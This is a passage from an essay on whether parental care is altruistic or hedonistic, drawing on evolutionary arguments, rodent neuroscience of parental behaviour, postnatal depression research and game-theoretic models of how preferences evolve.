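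Carruthers agrees with Sober and Wilson that people are sometimes altruistic, but his account weakens their argument for it. They thought an altruistic parent who believed a child needed help could act on that belief even if no feeling arose. On Carruthers's account, a desire always includes some pleasure or displeasure, conscious or not, so an altruist too exhausted to have any such response would be no more likely to help than a hedonist. The altruist's one remaining advantage would be not needing a belief about future feelings.

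There may be exceptions. *Liking versus Wanting* argues that people often form new goals without expecting anything good from them. The experiments on rats also suggest that a goal can outlast the feeling that set its value. When Wassum and colleagues blocked the amygdala's opioid receptors only during the final test, rats that had already learned to value the sugar water still worked harder for it. If parents are like this, a numb and exhausted father might get up for his daughter because of what he learned to value on better nights.

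### Would it still be concern for the child?

Suppose reinforcement hedonism is true, and Nora's concern for her son would eventually disappear if it never brought her pleasure. It may then seem that she never cared about him for his own sake.

Brunero developed a good reply to this while discussing Butler's old argument that people enjoy food because they already want it, so the desire for food can't be a desire for the pleasure that follows. Sober and Wilson answered that the desire for food might exist only because of a desire for pleasure. Brunero points out that "only because" can mean two things. A banker who gives to charity only because he believes it will reduce his taxes is using charity as a means. But a desire can also cause a warm feeling without being a means to it, as Barry's wish for his father's health does.

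Brunero also uses C. D. Broad's example of a doctor who goes abroad to treat the sick, knowing that life there will be less pleasant than at home. The doctor can be an altruist even if wanting to help is rewarding.

In reinforcement hedonism, pleasure helps explain why Nora still wants her son to be well, but she doesn't want this for the sake of pleasure. Similarly, a man might keep up his Welsh only because he enjoys speaking it, but when he says in Welsh that it is raining, he is talking about the rain, not his enjoyment.

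The difference could also show in what a parent does. Suppose Nora learns that an illness will end all her pleasure in her son within a year, and probably her concern for him too. If she wants him to be well for his own sake, she has a reason to act now in ways that will help him after she stops caring, perhaps by asking her sister to become his guardian or by putting money for him where she can't get it back. If she were an inferential hedonist, she would have a reason to do these things only if they would make her feel better, for example by easing her worry. Most parents would surely want to make such arrangements, though a hedonist could say that the worry explains this.

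Garson is right that concern for someone else's good can depend on pleasure and still be altruistic, although he keeps the name "hedonism" because the concern would disappear if its link with pleasure broke. The name matters less than what his view implies about why anyone should be moral. If he is right, an appeal to another person's good can motivate someone who expects nothing in return, but people who never find helping rewarding, even in imagination, will eventually stop wanting to help.

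If reinforcement hedonism is true, altruistic desires are less reliable than Sober and Wilson argued. They said that months of joyless care would undermine a hedonist's desire to help but leave an altruist's intact. If Garson is right, those months would weaken the altruist's desire too, though the persuasive book still would not.

Garson considers whether Sober and Wilson's argument could count against his own theory. It would then compare a mind in which only pleasure preserves ultimate desires with a mind in which something else can preserve them. He says that these minds differ in their basic machinery, so we can't assume that they need about the same energy, as Sober and Wilson did for altruism and hedonism. He is right about energy, but the argument about reliability still applies easily, because a parent whose concern lasted through a year without pleasure would have looked after a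 sick baby better than a parent whose concern faded within months.

It is useful that unpleasant experience can weaken most desires, since an animal that kept wanting a food that made it ill might die. But a child still needs care when caring becomes unpleasant, so selection might have exempted the desire for one's child's welfare from this rule. Garson says he has no argument that such a mechanism can't exist, and he calls this probably the strongest objection to his view. Alternatively, selection might have made care pleasant often enough to maintain the desire, and parents' brains do have reward circuits that respond to their children. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could study whether parents who lose the ability to feel pleasure for months at a time still want their children to be well.

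## Is an altruistic desire cheaper for the brain to use?

Suppose a hedonistic parent and an altruistic parent help their children on exactly the same occasions. Selection can't favour either of them for what they do, but it can favour the one whose mind does less work. In 2016 Schulz based a second evolutionary argument on this difference. He argued that animals that aren't egoists often need less time, concentration and attention to work out how to help, so selection often pushes animals away from purely egoistic helping.

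### What the egoist has to work out

A woman gathering food hears her son shout from a thorn bush. If she wants him to be safe for his own sake, she has to find out what is wrong and how to free him. If she is an egoist, she also has to work out whether freeing him is the best thing she can do for herself. That might depend on how bad she would feel if she left him there, how much food she would lose by stopping, and whether he will look after her when she is old.

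An altruist still has to weigh her desire to help against her other desires, such as the desire to eat. People do seem to weigh helping others against their own interests. *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people could give up money to spare others an unpleasant noise, or exert effort to earn money for them. Researchers successfully modelled such choices by combining the outcomes for both people. An altruist can include her son's safety directly in such a comparison, whereas an egoist has to do the extra work of converting it into some benefit to herself.

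Schulz, in *Applications of the Account of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, treats this question as a choice between two kinds of decision rule. An egoist decides everything by one general rule, which is to further its own interests. An altruist has a specialised rule for helping certain others. The specialised rule takes less thought, but it may lead the altruist to keep helping after helping has stopped being a good idea.

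A little algebra shows when this lost flexibility outweighs the saving. Suppose that applying the general rule costs *k* each time and gives the wrong answer with probability *m*, while the specialised rule takes no thought and is wrong with probability *e*. If each mistake costs *L*, the specialised rule is better when

(*e* − *m*)*L* < *k*.

Suppose a mistake reduces fitness 50 times as much as thinking does, and the general rule, which requires thinking, is wrong 1% of the time. The specialised rule, which requires none, is then better as long as it is wrong less than 3% of the time. If conditions change and it becomes wrong 10% of the time, the animal should go back to thinking. But if the animal can't find out what it needs to know, the general rule may be wrong more often than the specialised one, and then the specialised rule is better even if thinking takes no time or energy.

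### Help that is neither selfish nor altruistic

A reflex takes even less thought than an altruistic desire. Schulz accepts that the pressure away from egoism can produce altruists, but says it can also produce reflex-driven helpers, which are neither altruists nor egoists. For example, when touch sets off the reflex that releases a cow's milk, the cow isn't giving milk out of concern for anyone. Schulz adds "behaviorist" helpers, which focus on reciprocation. A monkey that simply groomed whichever monkeys had groomed it might be an example.

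The argument is therefore better evidence against pure egoism than for altruism. To support altruism, Schulz also has to explain why selection would produce a desire instead of a reflex. He developed a theory of this kind in a 2018 book. According to *Efficient Cognition*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks reflexes involve a lot of duplication. An animal might need separate connections to make it hide when it sees, hears or smells a predator. If it can represent the predator internally, it can link all three signals to that one representation. In one of his examples, this reduces the number of behavioural dispositions from 16 to eight.

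The same could be true of parents. Suppose three signs can show that a child is in trouble, and any of them might call for any of four responses. Linking each sign directly to each response takes 12 connections. If every sign instead leads to a desire to help the child, and that desire leads to the responses, seven connections are enough, although the parent then needs beliefs to choose among the responses. With only one sign and one response, linking them directly is simpler. So we should expect altruistic desires where helping is nearly always right but the way to help varies widely.

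### The helper's decision problem

An animal that can help others has to decide when to do so. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, call this the helper's decision problem. The right decision depends on how closely the animal is related to the recipient, how likely the recipient is to return the favour, and whether others punish refusals to help or reward helping. Each of these is hard to estimate, and the animal also has to combine them.

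For example, suppose that helping a cousin lowers an animal's own reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the cousin's by 4. Cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so the benefit counts for only 0.5, and selection would not favour helping. If there is also a 30% chance that the cousin will return a favour worth 2, that adds 0.6, and selection would favour helping. A 20% chance would add only 0.4, which is not enough. An animal would have to know its cousin very well to tell these two cases apart.

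Animals don't have to do this calculation. Piccinini and Schulz think the best that can usually evolve is a shortcut that gives the right answer reasonably often.

Piccinini and Schulz also argue that helping began as automatic behaviour. Bacteria and insects help one another without desires, and the cells in an animal's body often benefit other cells to their own detriment. Such mechanisms are easier for evolution to produce, and decision-making based on desires evolved from them. Many writers have assumed that we should explain helping egoistically unless someone proves otherwise. If Piccinini and Schulz are right, neither egoism nor altruism should be the default, and this assumption has made the case for egoism look stronger than it is. Their argument doesn't show which kind of desire to help came first once animals had desires.

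### Sorting desires by their origin

Piccinini and Schulz count any state that represents a goal as a desire, including a sudden urge to help someone. They classify desires by what they are for, as philosophers usually do, and also by what produced them. A desire has an egoistic origin if selection favoured the mechanism behind it only for increasing its owner's reproductive success. It has an altruistic origin if selection favoured the mechanism at least partly for increasing someone else's. The owner may benefit as well, so this category is broader than evolutionary altruism. Accidental by-products have a neutral origin.

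| Motive | What the helper wants | Origin of the desire | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical altruism | Another's welfare, for its own sake | Altruistic or neutral | An inborn urge to soothe a crying baby |
| Nonclassical altruism | Another's welfare, for its own sake | Egoistic | A soldier's learned concern for comrades |
| Impersonal agency | Something else, such as adventure | Any | Fighting for excitement and so protecting a village |
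| Egoism | The helper's own welfare | Any | Doing a favour to get one back |

Nonclassical altruism comes mainly from learning through rewards. Even sea slugs can learn this way, and the ability presumably evolved because it benefits the animal that learns. But a reward can strengthen only a desire the animal already has. Piccinini and Schulz conclude that nonclassical altruism depends on some other source of desires to help, which will often be classical altruism.

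Parental care is hard to classify under this scheme. Concern for one's own children presumably spread because it left parents with more surviving children, which sounds like an egoistic origin. But Piccinini and Schulz treat it as classical altruism, and they can point out that care also increases the child's own chances of reproducing. In describing their scheme, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives concern for *unrelated* members of one's group as a key example of a desire with an altruistic origin. Under either classification, egoism is false if the parent wants the child's welfare for its own sake.

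### An infant, a freeloader and a trader

Piccinini and Schulz expect different motives to evolve under different conditions. Helping a needy infant has benefited parents in nearly every human generation, whatever the local customs. The infant is easy to recognise, and its survival matters greatly to the parent's reproductive success. Parents therefore don't need to learn or calculate whether to help, and an inborn desire is enough. A reflex would be too rigid, because a hungry baby and a feverish one need different things. Piccinini and Schulz expect classical altruism towards needy infants, other relatives and partners, and perhaps towards injured members of the group.

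Piccinini and Schulz add that an egoist might fail to help relatives even with unlimited time to think. Suppose a woman could give up having one child so that her sister could raise three more. Hamilton's rule favors this, since full sisters have a relatedness of one half, and half of three is more than one. But if the woman's sense of her own good tracks only her own reproduction, she will refuse. They think it biologically implausible that an egoist's sense of its own good would track inclusive fitness instead. Their conclusion seems hasty, because if selection could make a woman want her sister to flourish, it could presumably also make her enjoy seeing that happen.

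Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats all depend on their groups, but members can come and go, and some take help without giving any, so an inborn desire to help everyone in the group would let freeloaders prosper.

Suppose that helping costs 1 and brings back 3 if the recipient returns it. In half of all generations 80% of recipients return help, and in the other half only 10% do. Each animal has 100 chances to help in its lifetime. A learner helps the first ten times and carries on only if it has come out ahead. The net gains are roughly these:

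| Strategy | When 80% return help | When 10% return help | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn desire to help everyone | 140 | −70 | 35 |
| Learned desire to help | 140 | −7 | 67 |
| Perfect calculation, before its costs | 160 | 20 | 90 |

Learning does much better than an inborn desire because conditions vary from one generation to the next but stay the same within a lifetime. If 80% returned help in every generation, the animal would have nothing to learn, and the inborn desire would do just as well. Perfect calculation beats learning only if each calculation reduces the payoff by less than about 0.24, and no real animal could predict perfectly who will return a favour.

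According to Piccinini and Schulz, the learning works partly through bonding. Shared rituals release hormones such as oxytocin and make a partner's company rewarding, which reinforces the desire to help that partner. The group also rewards helpers with food, status or mates, and may attack or expel freeloaders. Partners might also value someone who helps without calculating, but the efficiency argument doesn't depend on that.

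Finally, suppose a stranger offers a good knife for a basket of fish. Neither evolution nor past experience can settle whether this knife is worth this basket. But the terms are clear and both sides hand over their goods at once, so there isn't much to work out. Piccinini and Schulz expect egoism in exchanges like this.

It would be harder to decide whether to help a stranger who offers nothing but might return the favour one day. Piccinini and Schulz say that egoists often lack the information to make such decisions well. But an egoist who doesn't know whether helping will benefit them can refuse. An altruist has an advantage over this egoist only if helping in such cases has usually benefited the helper, so that selection or learning has produced a desire that the individual couldn't justify by calculation.

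### Could the egoist just remember that helping pays?

An egoist can reuse earlier reasoning. A father could store the rule "helping my child feels good" and act on it almost as fast as an altruist acts on concern for the child, avoiding nearly all the work that Schulz says egoists have to do.

Schulz had already argued in 2013 that such a mind would be evolutionarily unstable if the rule were a "sticky" belief that never changed. He thinks beliefs and desires are worth having because they simplify complicated decisions. A fixed belief that always leads from the desire for pleasure to the same desire to help doesn't seem to simplify anything. Schulz expects selection to replace it with full altruism, or with a reflex where a reflex is good enough.

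This would be convincing if the extra step used much time or energy. If it takes a fraction of a second, selection might be too weak to remove it, and the father could remain an egoist indefinitely. The reply also doesn't address stored beliefs that can change. A bat could store the belief that feeding a certain neighbour gets it fed in return, and drop that belief when the neighbour stops reciprocating. It would save about as much work as a bat with a learned desire to help. So stored beliefs are a stronger objection to nonclassical altruism than to inborn concern for one's children.

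However, storing rules may turn egoists into altruists. Stich points out that people will often keep instrumental desires after losing the beliefs behind them, as his runner Tom did, unless the mind tracks which beliefs led to each desire and deletes the desire when one of those beliefs changes. This tracking presumably takes effort. An egoist could save that effort by storing the desire to help and forgetting the reason for it, but would then want to help for its own sake.

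This seems a better argument for altruism than the claim that sticky beliefs are unstable, because it only requires the mind to keep poor records and doesn't require selection to remove a single tiny step. But it makes altruism a side effect of saving effort, not something selection favoured for its own advantages, and it leaves open how long such desires would last.

### Does a selfish origin make a desire selfish?

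Some people might deny that a soldier is really an altruist if he learned to care about his comrades through rewards and punishments. The Stanford Encyclopedia refers to a "taint" of egoism in such cases, although Piccinini and Schulz count them as altruism.

Stich considers a similar objection, that a desire which began as a means to something else can never become ultimate. He replies that this makes a desire's history matter more than it did in the traditional debate. The same reply works for the soldier. If he wants his friend to survive and doesn't want this as a means to anything else, he is a counterexample to egoism however he came to want it, and reinforcement hedonists can accept this.

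The Encyclopedia goes further and says that the scheme counts even an instrumental desire for another's welfare as nonclassical altruism. This misdescribes the 2018 paper, which restricts the label to ultimate desires. Without this restriction, a shopkeeper who wanted his customers to stay healthy only so that they would keep buying from him would count as an altruist, and egoists could agree that altruism exists.

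A desire's origin may still help predict whether it lasts. Piccinini and Schulz suggest that rewarding people for wanting to help, while strengthening their bonds, could produce a willingness to help that continues after the rewards end. If people stopped helping as soon as the rewards ended, they would look more like egoists.

The origin is difficult to identify in practice. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-old children would cross a room to pick up a clothespin an experimenter had dropped, even if they had to stop playing with a new toy and got no reward. This might be classical altruism, but as the Encyclopedia notes, adults might have rewarded the children for helping in the past, or the children might have wanted approval.

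Chandra Sripada has proposed that natural selection gave people a mechanism for learning local cultural norms and wanting to follow them for their own sake, because such a mechanism helps people coordinate. Stich suggests that where the norms require helping others, people would acquire ultimate desires to help, and evolution alone couldn't explain their altruism. But someone may help only out of a desire to obey the norm, which isn't altruism.

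### Is the saving large enough to matter?

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schulz doesn't explain how to measure cognitive efficiency. We could subtract effort from performance or divide performance by effort, and the two methods can give different rankings. Suppose that an egoist scores 100 for the quality of its decisions with 20 units of effort, and an altruist scores 85 with 10. The egoist is more efficient if we subtract (80 to 75), but the altruist is more efficient if we divide (8.5 to 5).

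The review also objects that animals with reflexes don't store and consider a list of possible behaviours, so it is unclear how to compare the resources reflexes use with the resources thinking uses. This is a bigger problem for Schulz's comparison of desires with reflexes than for his comparison of altruists with egoists, who both use beliefs and desires. Another objection applies to both comparisons. Saving resources increases reproductive success only if the animal can do something useful with them. Growing a bigger body, for example, is no advantage where there isn't enough food to maintain it.

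An altruistic desire probably saves the brain very little energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and hard thinking might add 1 watt. If an egoist spent an extra ten seconds thinking on 100 occasions a day, the extra thinking would use about 1,000 joules, or a quarter of a food calorie.

Time could matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one child in 100 has an accident in which a few seconds matter, and that an egoistic parent's hesitation is fatal in one of every 100 such accidents. Hesitation would then kill one child in 10,000, which might be just enough for selection to act on in a population of about 10,000. But if the altruistic parent reaches the child sooner, the two parents no longer behave alike, so this part of the argument is about reliability again. Saving attention could help even if both parents acted equally fast, because a parent who doesn't have to think about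 personal benefits could watch for snakes at the same time.

Psychologists could test whether parents work out what they would gain before helping their children by giving them a distracting task, which should slow their helping if they do. If it didn't, that would be evidence against this kind of calculation, but the parents could still be egoists following a stored rule, or be helping by reflex. Researchers could test for a reflex by making the usual response fail, since a parent acting by reflex wouldn't look for another way to help.

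## What does the biology of parental care show about the motive?

The arguments so far start from what selection would have favoured and infer what parents probably want. Neuroscientists have instead studied the brain directly, by finding cells that parental care depends on and switching them on and off. Most of this work uses rats and mice, which feed, warm and groom their helpless young and carry strays back to the nest.

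The rival accounts of motive imply different brain mechanisms. If an animal follows HED, doing only what it expects to feel best, its care should depend on pleasure or distress and should fail when that feeling is absent. If it follows ALT, signs that its young need help should be able to produce care without an intervening feeling.

### The parental hub

The most important region for parental care is the medial preoptic area, a small part of the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews experiments in which damage to this area stopped female rats from retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, without grossly affecting movement or perception. Researchers have since found the same in mice, marmosets and sheep.

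Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, traced much of this effect to cells that produce a signalling molecule called galanin. They used a virus to kill about 60% of these cells in mice. Male mice normally look after pups three weeks after mating. Nine of 12 control males did so after receiving the same virus, which could not kill their cells because they lacked an added gene it needs. Only two of the 14 males that had lost more than half of their galanin cells looked after pups. Most mothers with similar losses failed to retrieve their pups. Killing a comparable share of a different cell type in the same area had no effect on the males' parenting.

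Wu and colleagues also made galanin cells respond to light and switched them on in virgin males, which usually attack pups. The males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light but in only 2 of 18 with it, and with the light on they often groomed the pups instead.

This circuit gives mixed support to Sober and Wilson's claim that selection would have provided parents with backups. Rodents do have backups for noticing their young. According to Jamieson and Kohl, a mother that loses one sense responds to pups almost as well as before, and has serious trouble only after losing two or more. But signals from these senses converge on the medial preoptic area, where losing little more than half of one type of cell can end care. If a parent had a second motive that worked through the same cells, the damage would remove both. Perhaps there was no selection against this weakness, since few wild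 mice lose only those cells.

### Care before reward

Hormones prepare the hub for motherhood. Progesterone and oestradiol rise steeply in late pregnancy, and by then a female mouse treats pups as well as a mother does. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (Ammari et al., 2023) showed that this improvement depends on both hormones acting on the galanin cells, because deleting the receptor for either one from those cells abolished it. The hormones make the cells less active overall but more responsive to pups in particular.

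Another hormone, prolactin, is best known for its role in milk production, but it also acts on the medial preoptic area. Mice without prolactin receptors there still produce milk but don't look after their pups. Oxytocin seems to matter mainly for getting care started. Mice that lack it are slow to begin caring for their pups, but then do it surprisingly well.

A pregnant mouse becomes a good carer before her own pups have given her any pleasure, so pleasure from them can't have created her tendency to care. This is consistent with Garson's reinforcement hedonism, because he allows for innate desires and claims only that pleasure keeps them going.

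Experience can also produce care without the hormones of pregnancy. Virgin rats find unfamiliar pups aversive but begin to care for them after repeated exposure, even if researchers have removed the rats' ovaries or pituitary glands.

### Reaching a pup and caring for it

The medial preoptic area sends signals to the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine in the midbrain, and dopamine cells there act on the nucleus accumbens. *A Scientometric Approach to Review the Role of the Medial Preoptic Area* describes the neuroscientist Michael Numan's model, in which the accumbens then stops inhibiting the ventral pallidum and the animal responds to the pups. The accumbens and the ventral pallidum are also where blocking opioids stopped hunger from increasing rats' liking for sugar water. Parental care therefore uses some of the same regions as pleasure, as a hedonist might expect.

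However, the link to dopamine accounts for only part of parental behaviour. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, found that galanin cells form largely separate pools, each signalling to a different place. One pool connects to a midbrain region that helps to control movement. When the researchers stimulated that connection, mice groomed pups more but were no more willing to climb a barrier to reach them. When they stimulated the connection to the ventral tegmental area, mice climbed the barrier more often but treated the pups no differently once they arrived, and virgin males climbed over and attacked them.

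So the drive to reach a pup isn't the same as concern for it. Kohl and colleagues point out that this neural connection is naturally active only during parenting, when the drive and the care occur together. But given the experiment, we can't treat dopamine activity as evidence of concern, or of pleasure in caring, just because it makes an animal seek out its young.

Virgin female mice show the reverse combination. Many care for pups they come across, but *Wired for motherhood* describes an experiment by Hauser and Gandelman in which virgins pressed a lever for a pup much less often than nursing mothers did. An animal can evidently look after a pup without being willing to work hard to get one.

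### Working for pups

Psychologists have known for decades that mother rats will work to reach pups. In *Bar Press Behavior Reinforced by Pup Retrieval*, Viemeister, Pierce and Tyler housed each mother with her litter in the nest area of a chamber. Pressing a bar let her into a second area that held one more pup, which she could carry back to the nest. Mothers pressed the bar at high rates and continued to do so.

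This shows that getting the pup is rewarding, in the sense that it strengthens the behaviour that leads to it. It doesn't show whether the mother wants the pup or the pleasure the pup brings. The mother already had young in the nest and could enjoy their warmth and touch without pressing anything, which counts against the simplest hedonistic explanation. But she may have enjoyed the retrieving itself.

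Researchers could try to separate the two motives by letting a mother press a bar that warms a cold pup in another cage, where she can neither reach nor hear it. If she kept pressing, she would be getting little for herself, but if she didn't press, she might not have understood what the bar did.

### Pups or cocaine

Another method lets the animal choose between places. Mattson (2001), in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, adapted it to compare pups with cocaine at different times after birth. In the first days after birth, many mothers strongly prefer the place where they have been with pups, but later in lactation most prefer the place where they have had cocaine. The popular claim that pups are more rewarding than cocaine is therefore true of only some mothers, some of the time.

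Pereira and Morrell (2020), in *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, used the choice between pups and cocaine to study how mother rats set priorities. On each of four days, a mother spent an hour with her eight pups in one compartment and half an hour in another after a small dose of cocaine. The next day she could move freely between the compartments for an hour, with no pups or cocaine present. Just before this test, the researchers injected some mothers with a local anaesthetic that briefly silenced one of three neighbouring parts of the frontal cortex. They gave other mothers a simpler choice between a pup compartment and one that had always been empty. They also watched how treated mothers cared for pups at home.

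| Part silenced | Pup place or cocaine place? | Pup place or empty place? | Care at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infralimbic | 78% chose cocaine, none chose pups | Pup place | Severely disrupted |
| Prelimbic | 71% chose pups, none chose cocaine | Pup place | Normal |
| Anterior cingulate | No clear change | Pup place | Slower to gather the pups |

The infralimbic results are the most interesting for the question of motive. With the infralimbic cortex silenced, none of seven mothers gathered her whole litter, and three didn't fetch a single pup. They spent most of the time eating, drinking or resting. The seven mothers given salt water instead all brought every pup back. Yet silencing the infralimbic cortex didn't weaken other mothers' preference for the pup place over the empty one.

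A mother rat can apparently neglect her pups while still being attracted to a place that they made attractive. This is a problem for the idea that mother rats care for pups simply because pups are rewarding. Pereira and Morrell suggest that the infralimbic cortex gives pups priority when other things compete for the mother's attention. A hedonist could agree and say that food and rest had temporarily become better sources of pleasure than the pups.

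The place test can't distinguish between the two motives. A mother might return to the compartment to look for her pups, or because it had come to feel pleasant. She had also spent two hours away from her litter before each session with them, so she may have partly been remembering the relief of nursing.

### Blocking dopamine and opioids

If dopamine supplied the pleasure of parenthood, blocking it would be a good test of HED. The results depend on the kind of care. *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect* cites work in which depleting dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, specifically disrupted retrieving. In 1999 Keer and Stern found that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens made mother rats retrieve and lick their pups less but nurse them more.

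The division isn't absolute. *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood*, a 2025 review, reports that inactivating the ventral tegmental area stops nursing as well as retrieving, though the inactivation may also silence cells that don't make dopamine.

A mother has to cross the cage to fetch a pup, whereas hungry pups come to her and attach themselves. Dopamine seems to matter most when the mother must initiate contact, which fits Berridge's view that dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking". These experiments separate active from passive care, but they don't show whether the mother is motivated by the pup's safety or by the pleasure of having it back.

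Dopamine may also help animals learn to care for young. Jamieson and Kohl describe work on virgin female mice in which dopamine cells were most active during contact with a pup and became less active as the mice got better at retrieving pups. Silencing the cells during contact made the mice worse at retrieving later. Reinforcement hedonism requires a learning process of this kind, but the researchers measured dopamine, not pleasure, so a critic of Garson can accept all of these findings.

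Opioids are more closely connected with pleasure, and their effects seem at first hard for a hedonist to explain. In rats, morphine suppresses maternal behaviour, while a drug that blocks opioid receptors increases nursing. If mothers nursed for opioid pleasure, blocking the receptors should have reduced nursing.

A hedonist can reply that mothers care for their pups to relieve their own discomfort. A mother on morphine already feels comfortable, so she has less reason to seek comfort from her pups, while a mother whose own opioids no longer work has more. If parents help for the sake of relief, we would expect them to help less when a drug provides it instead. But morphine also sedates animals and might act directly on the parental hub, in which case an altruistic mother would neglect her pups too.

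### Distress, hunger and danger

The hedonist has a better case with a pup's distress calls, as with a baby's crying in people. In female mice, the calls activate cells in the lateral habenula, a brain region, that represent the unpleasantness of the sound. Those cells are also active while the mouse fetches the pup, and damage to the region disrupts fetching in first-time mothers. A mouse that wanted only to stop the noise might behave this way.

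However, as virgin females get used to pups, the pathway that makes pups unpleasant weakens and the females become better carers. If relief from an unpleasant sound were their whole motive, care should decline as the sound became easier to bear. The hedonist would have to add that pleasure replaces relief as the motive, and there is some support for this, because the same experience also engages dopamine cells.

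HED also implies that a hungry mother compares how eating and caring would make her feel. Mouse brains seem to resolve part of this conflict more directly. Hunger cells inhibit cells in the medial preoptic area, and food-deprived virgin females may neglect or attack pups. Stimulating certain cells in the medial preoptic area, in turn, suppresses eating. Two systems that inhibit each other look more like a pluralist's separate desires than a single calculation of pleasure, though inhibition may simply be how the brain makes pups less appealing to a hungry animal.

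Mice provide a case similar to the child on the ice. A frightened mother mouse tends to run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing, although fleeing would presumably relieve her own fear sooner. But she may also be distressed about the pup, and she cannot report which feeling was worse.

### What a reward circuit can't tell us

Even if every act of maternal care passed through reward circuits, mothers could be either hedonists whose goal is the reward or altruists whose concern for their young grew or survived because it was rewarding. The Scientist, reporting on the work of Kohl and colleagues, quotes a comment that evolution's payoff comes too late to reinforce care, "so the reward is internal". That is a reasonable explanation of why parents keep providing care, but the internal reward need not be their goal.

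Rodents might also lack the relevant kind of desire. HED and ALT both require beliefs, either about one's own future feelings or about the welfare of one's young, and a mouse may have neither. When Wu and colleagues used light to activate the galanin cells of mouse fathers, the fathers groomed their pups more but crouched over them less. If the light had strengthened a desire for the pups' welfare, we might expect the fathers to have done more of whatever the pups needed. It seems instead to have triggered one of several parental behaviors.

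On the other hand, rats don't inherit a habit of pressing bars, so mothers that learn to do it appear to have a goal that involves a pup. That goal may only be to have the pup in the nest, which isn't clearly a desire for the pup's good.

### Parents who have lost their pleasure

People have the beliefs that the debate requires, but researchers can't silence parts of a human mother's brain. Brain scans show that cues from an infant activate the ventral striatum and the ventral tegmental area in mothers, often more strongly when the infant is their own. Jamieson and Kohl add that the strength of the response correlates with measures of attachment. These regions are involved in wanting and learning as well as pleasure, so the scans don't show that mothers are pursuing pleasure.

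Postnatal depression is probably the nearest thing to an experiment on whether mothers care for their babies only for pleasure. Loss of pleasure is one of the main symptoms, and a mother may get no enjoyment from a baby she had looked forward to for months. If pleasure were her only motive, we would expect her to stop looking after the baby.

Mothers with postnatal depression usually keep looking after their babies, although the quality of care often suffers. In 2000, Lovejoy and colleagues combined 46 observational studies of depressed mothers, not all of whom had babies. Depression was most strongly linked to irritable or hostile behaviour towards the child, somewhat less strongly to withdrawal, and least strongly to a lack of warm, positive behaviour. If loss of pleasure were the main problem, we might have expected warm and playful behaviour to suffer most.

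This is evidence against the idea that parents care for their children only because they enjoy it, but it is much weaker evidence against HED, which says that people also act to avoid pain. Depression dulls pleasure but often makes guilt worse, so a depressed hedonist could have a stronger reason to avoid neglecting the baby. A mother may also keep caring for the baby out of habit or a sense of duty, neither of which is a desire for the baby's welfare. The studies are also imperfect tests because they compare mothers by their level of depression, and some depressed mothers still enjoy their children.

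A steep decline in care would not refute altruism either. Depressed people sleep badly, tire easily and find it hard to concentrate. A depressed mother who wanted nothing more than her baby's health might still miss the signs of hunger or lack the energy to respond to them.

A better study would recruit parents who no longer took pleasure in their child and would separately measure how guilty they expected to feel if their care lapsed. It would follow them for months, because reinforcement hedonism predicts that care will decline gradually, whereas HED predicts that it will stop once the parent expects to get nothing from it. It would also include needs that were new to the parents, such as managing a child's newly diagnosed allergy, because habit can't explain how parents respond to those. If parents who expected neither pleasure nor guilt kept meeting such needs, HED would be very hard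 to defend, and the main remaining rival to altruism would be a sense of duty.

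## Which goals survive in mathematical models and simulated evolution?

Sober and Wilson had no mathematical model of how different motives would spread, as a reviewer in the London Review of Books complained. Economists had already begun to build such models. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, every individual has a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how much the individual values them. Individuals meet, usually in pairs, and each does what its formula ranks highest. Their choices determine how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit the formula.

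In many of these models, someone who values something besides their own reproductive success does not necessarily lose to someone who values nothing else. One reason is that other people react to what a person wants.

### When others can see what you want

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, compared altruistic and selfish individuals who know each other's preferences. They found that altruism can survive if more effort by one partner makes effort more worthwhile for the other, but selfishness wins if it makes effort less worthwhile.

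Suppose two people hunt together, and someone who puts in effort *x* while the partner puts in *y* gets a payoff of *x*(3 + *y*/2 − *x*). Two selfish hunters each put in 2 and get 4. An altruist who values the partner's payoff a third as much as their own will put in more than 2. A selfish partner who knows this will also work harder, because the altruist's extra effort makes the partner's own effort more productive. The altruist gains more from the partner's extra effort than they lose by working harder themselves. The table gives the payoff to a lone individual of one kind in a population of the other.

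| | Partners know each other's motives | Motives are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist among selfish hunters, who get 4.00 from one another | 4.02 | 3.97 |
| Selfish hunter among altruists, who get 4.22 from one another | 4.18 | 4.25 |

When hunters can see each other's motives, a partner works harder in response to an altruist's concern. Altruists can therefore spread in a selfish population, and an altruistic population can keep selfish hunters from spreading. When motives are hidden, the partner no longer responds this way, and both results reverse.

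If the two were rivals, with payoffs of *x*(3 − *y*/2 − *x*), altruism would fail even when visible. The altruist would hold back to spare the rival, who would take advantage by doing more. The altruist would get 1.41, less than the 1.44 each player would get if both were selfish.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that which behaviour is evolutionarily stable depends on whether people can see each other's preferences. If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of behaving would give the pair more in total. Otherwise a new type could spread by behaving like everyone else towards the existing types while cooperating better with its own. If preferences are hidden and people meet at random, then in a stable outcome nobody could leave more offspring by changing only their own behaviour. Altruism therefore disappears wherever it makes people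 leave fewer offspring than they could.

Visible altruism may benefit hunters, but it can't explain why mothers care for newborns, because a newborn can't work out its mother's motives and treat her better if they are altruistic.

### Asking "what if everyone did this?"

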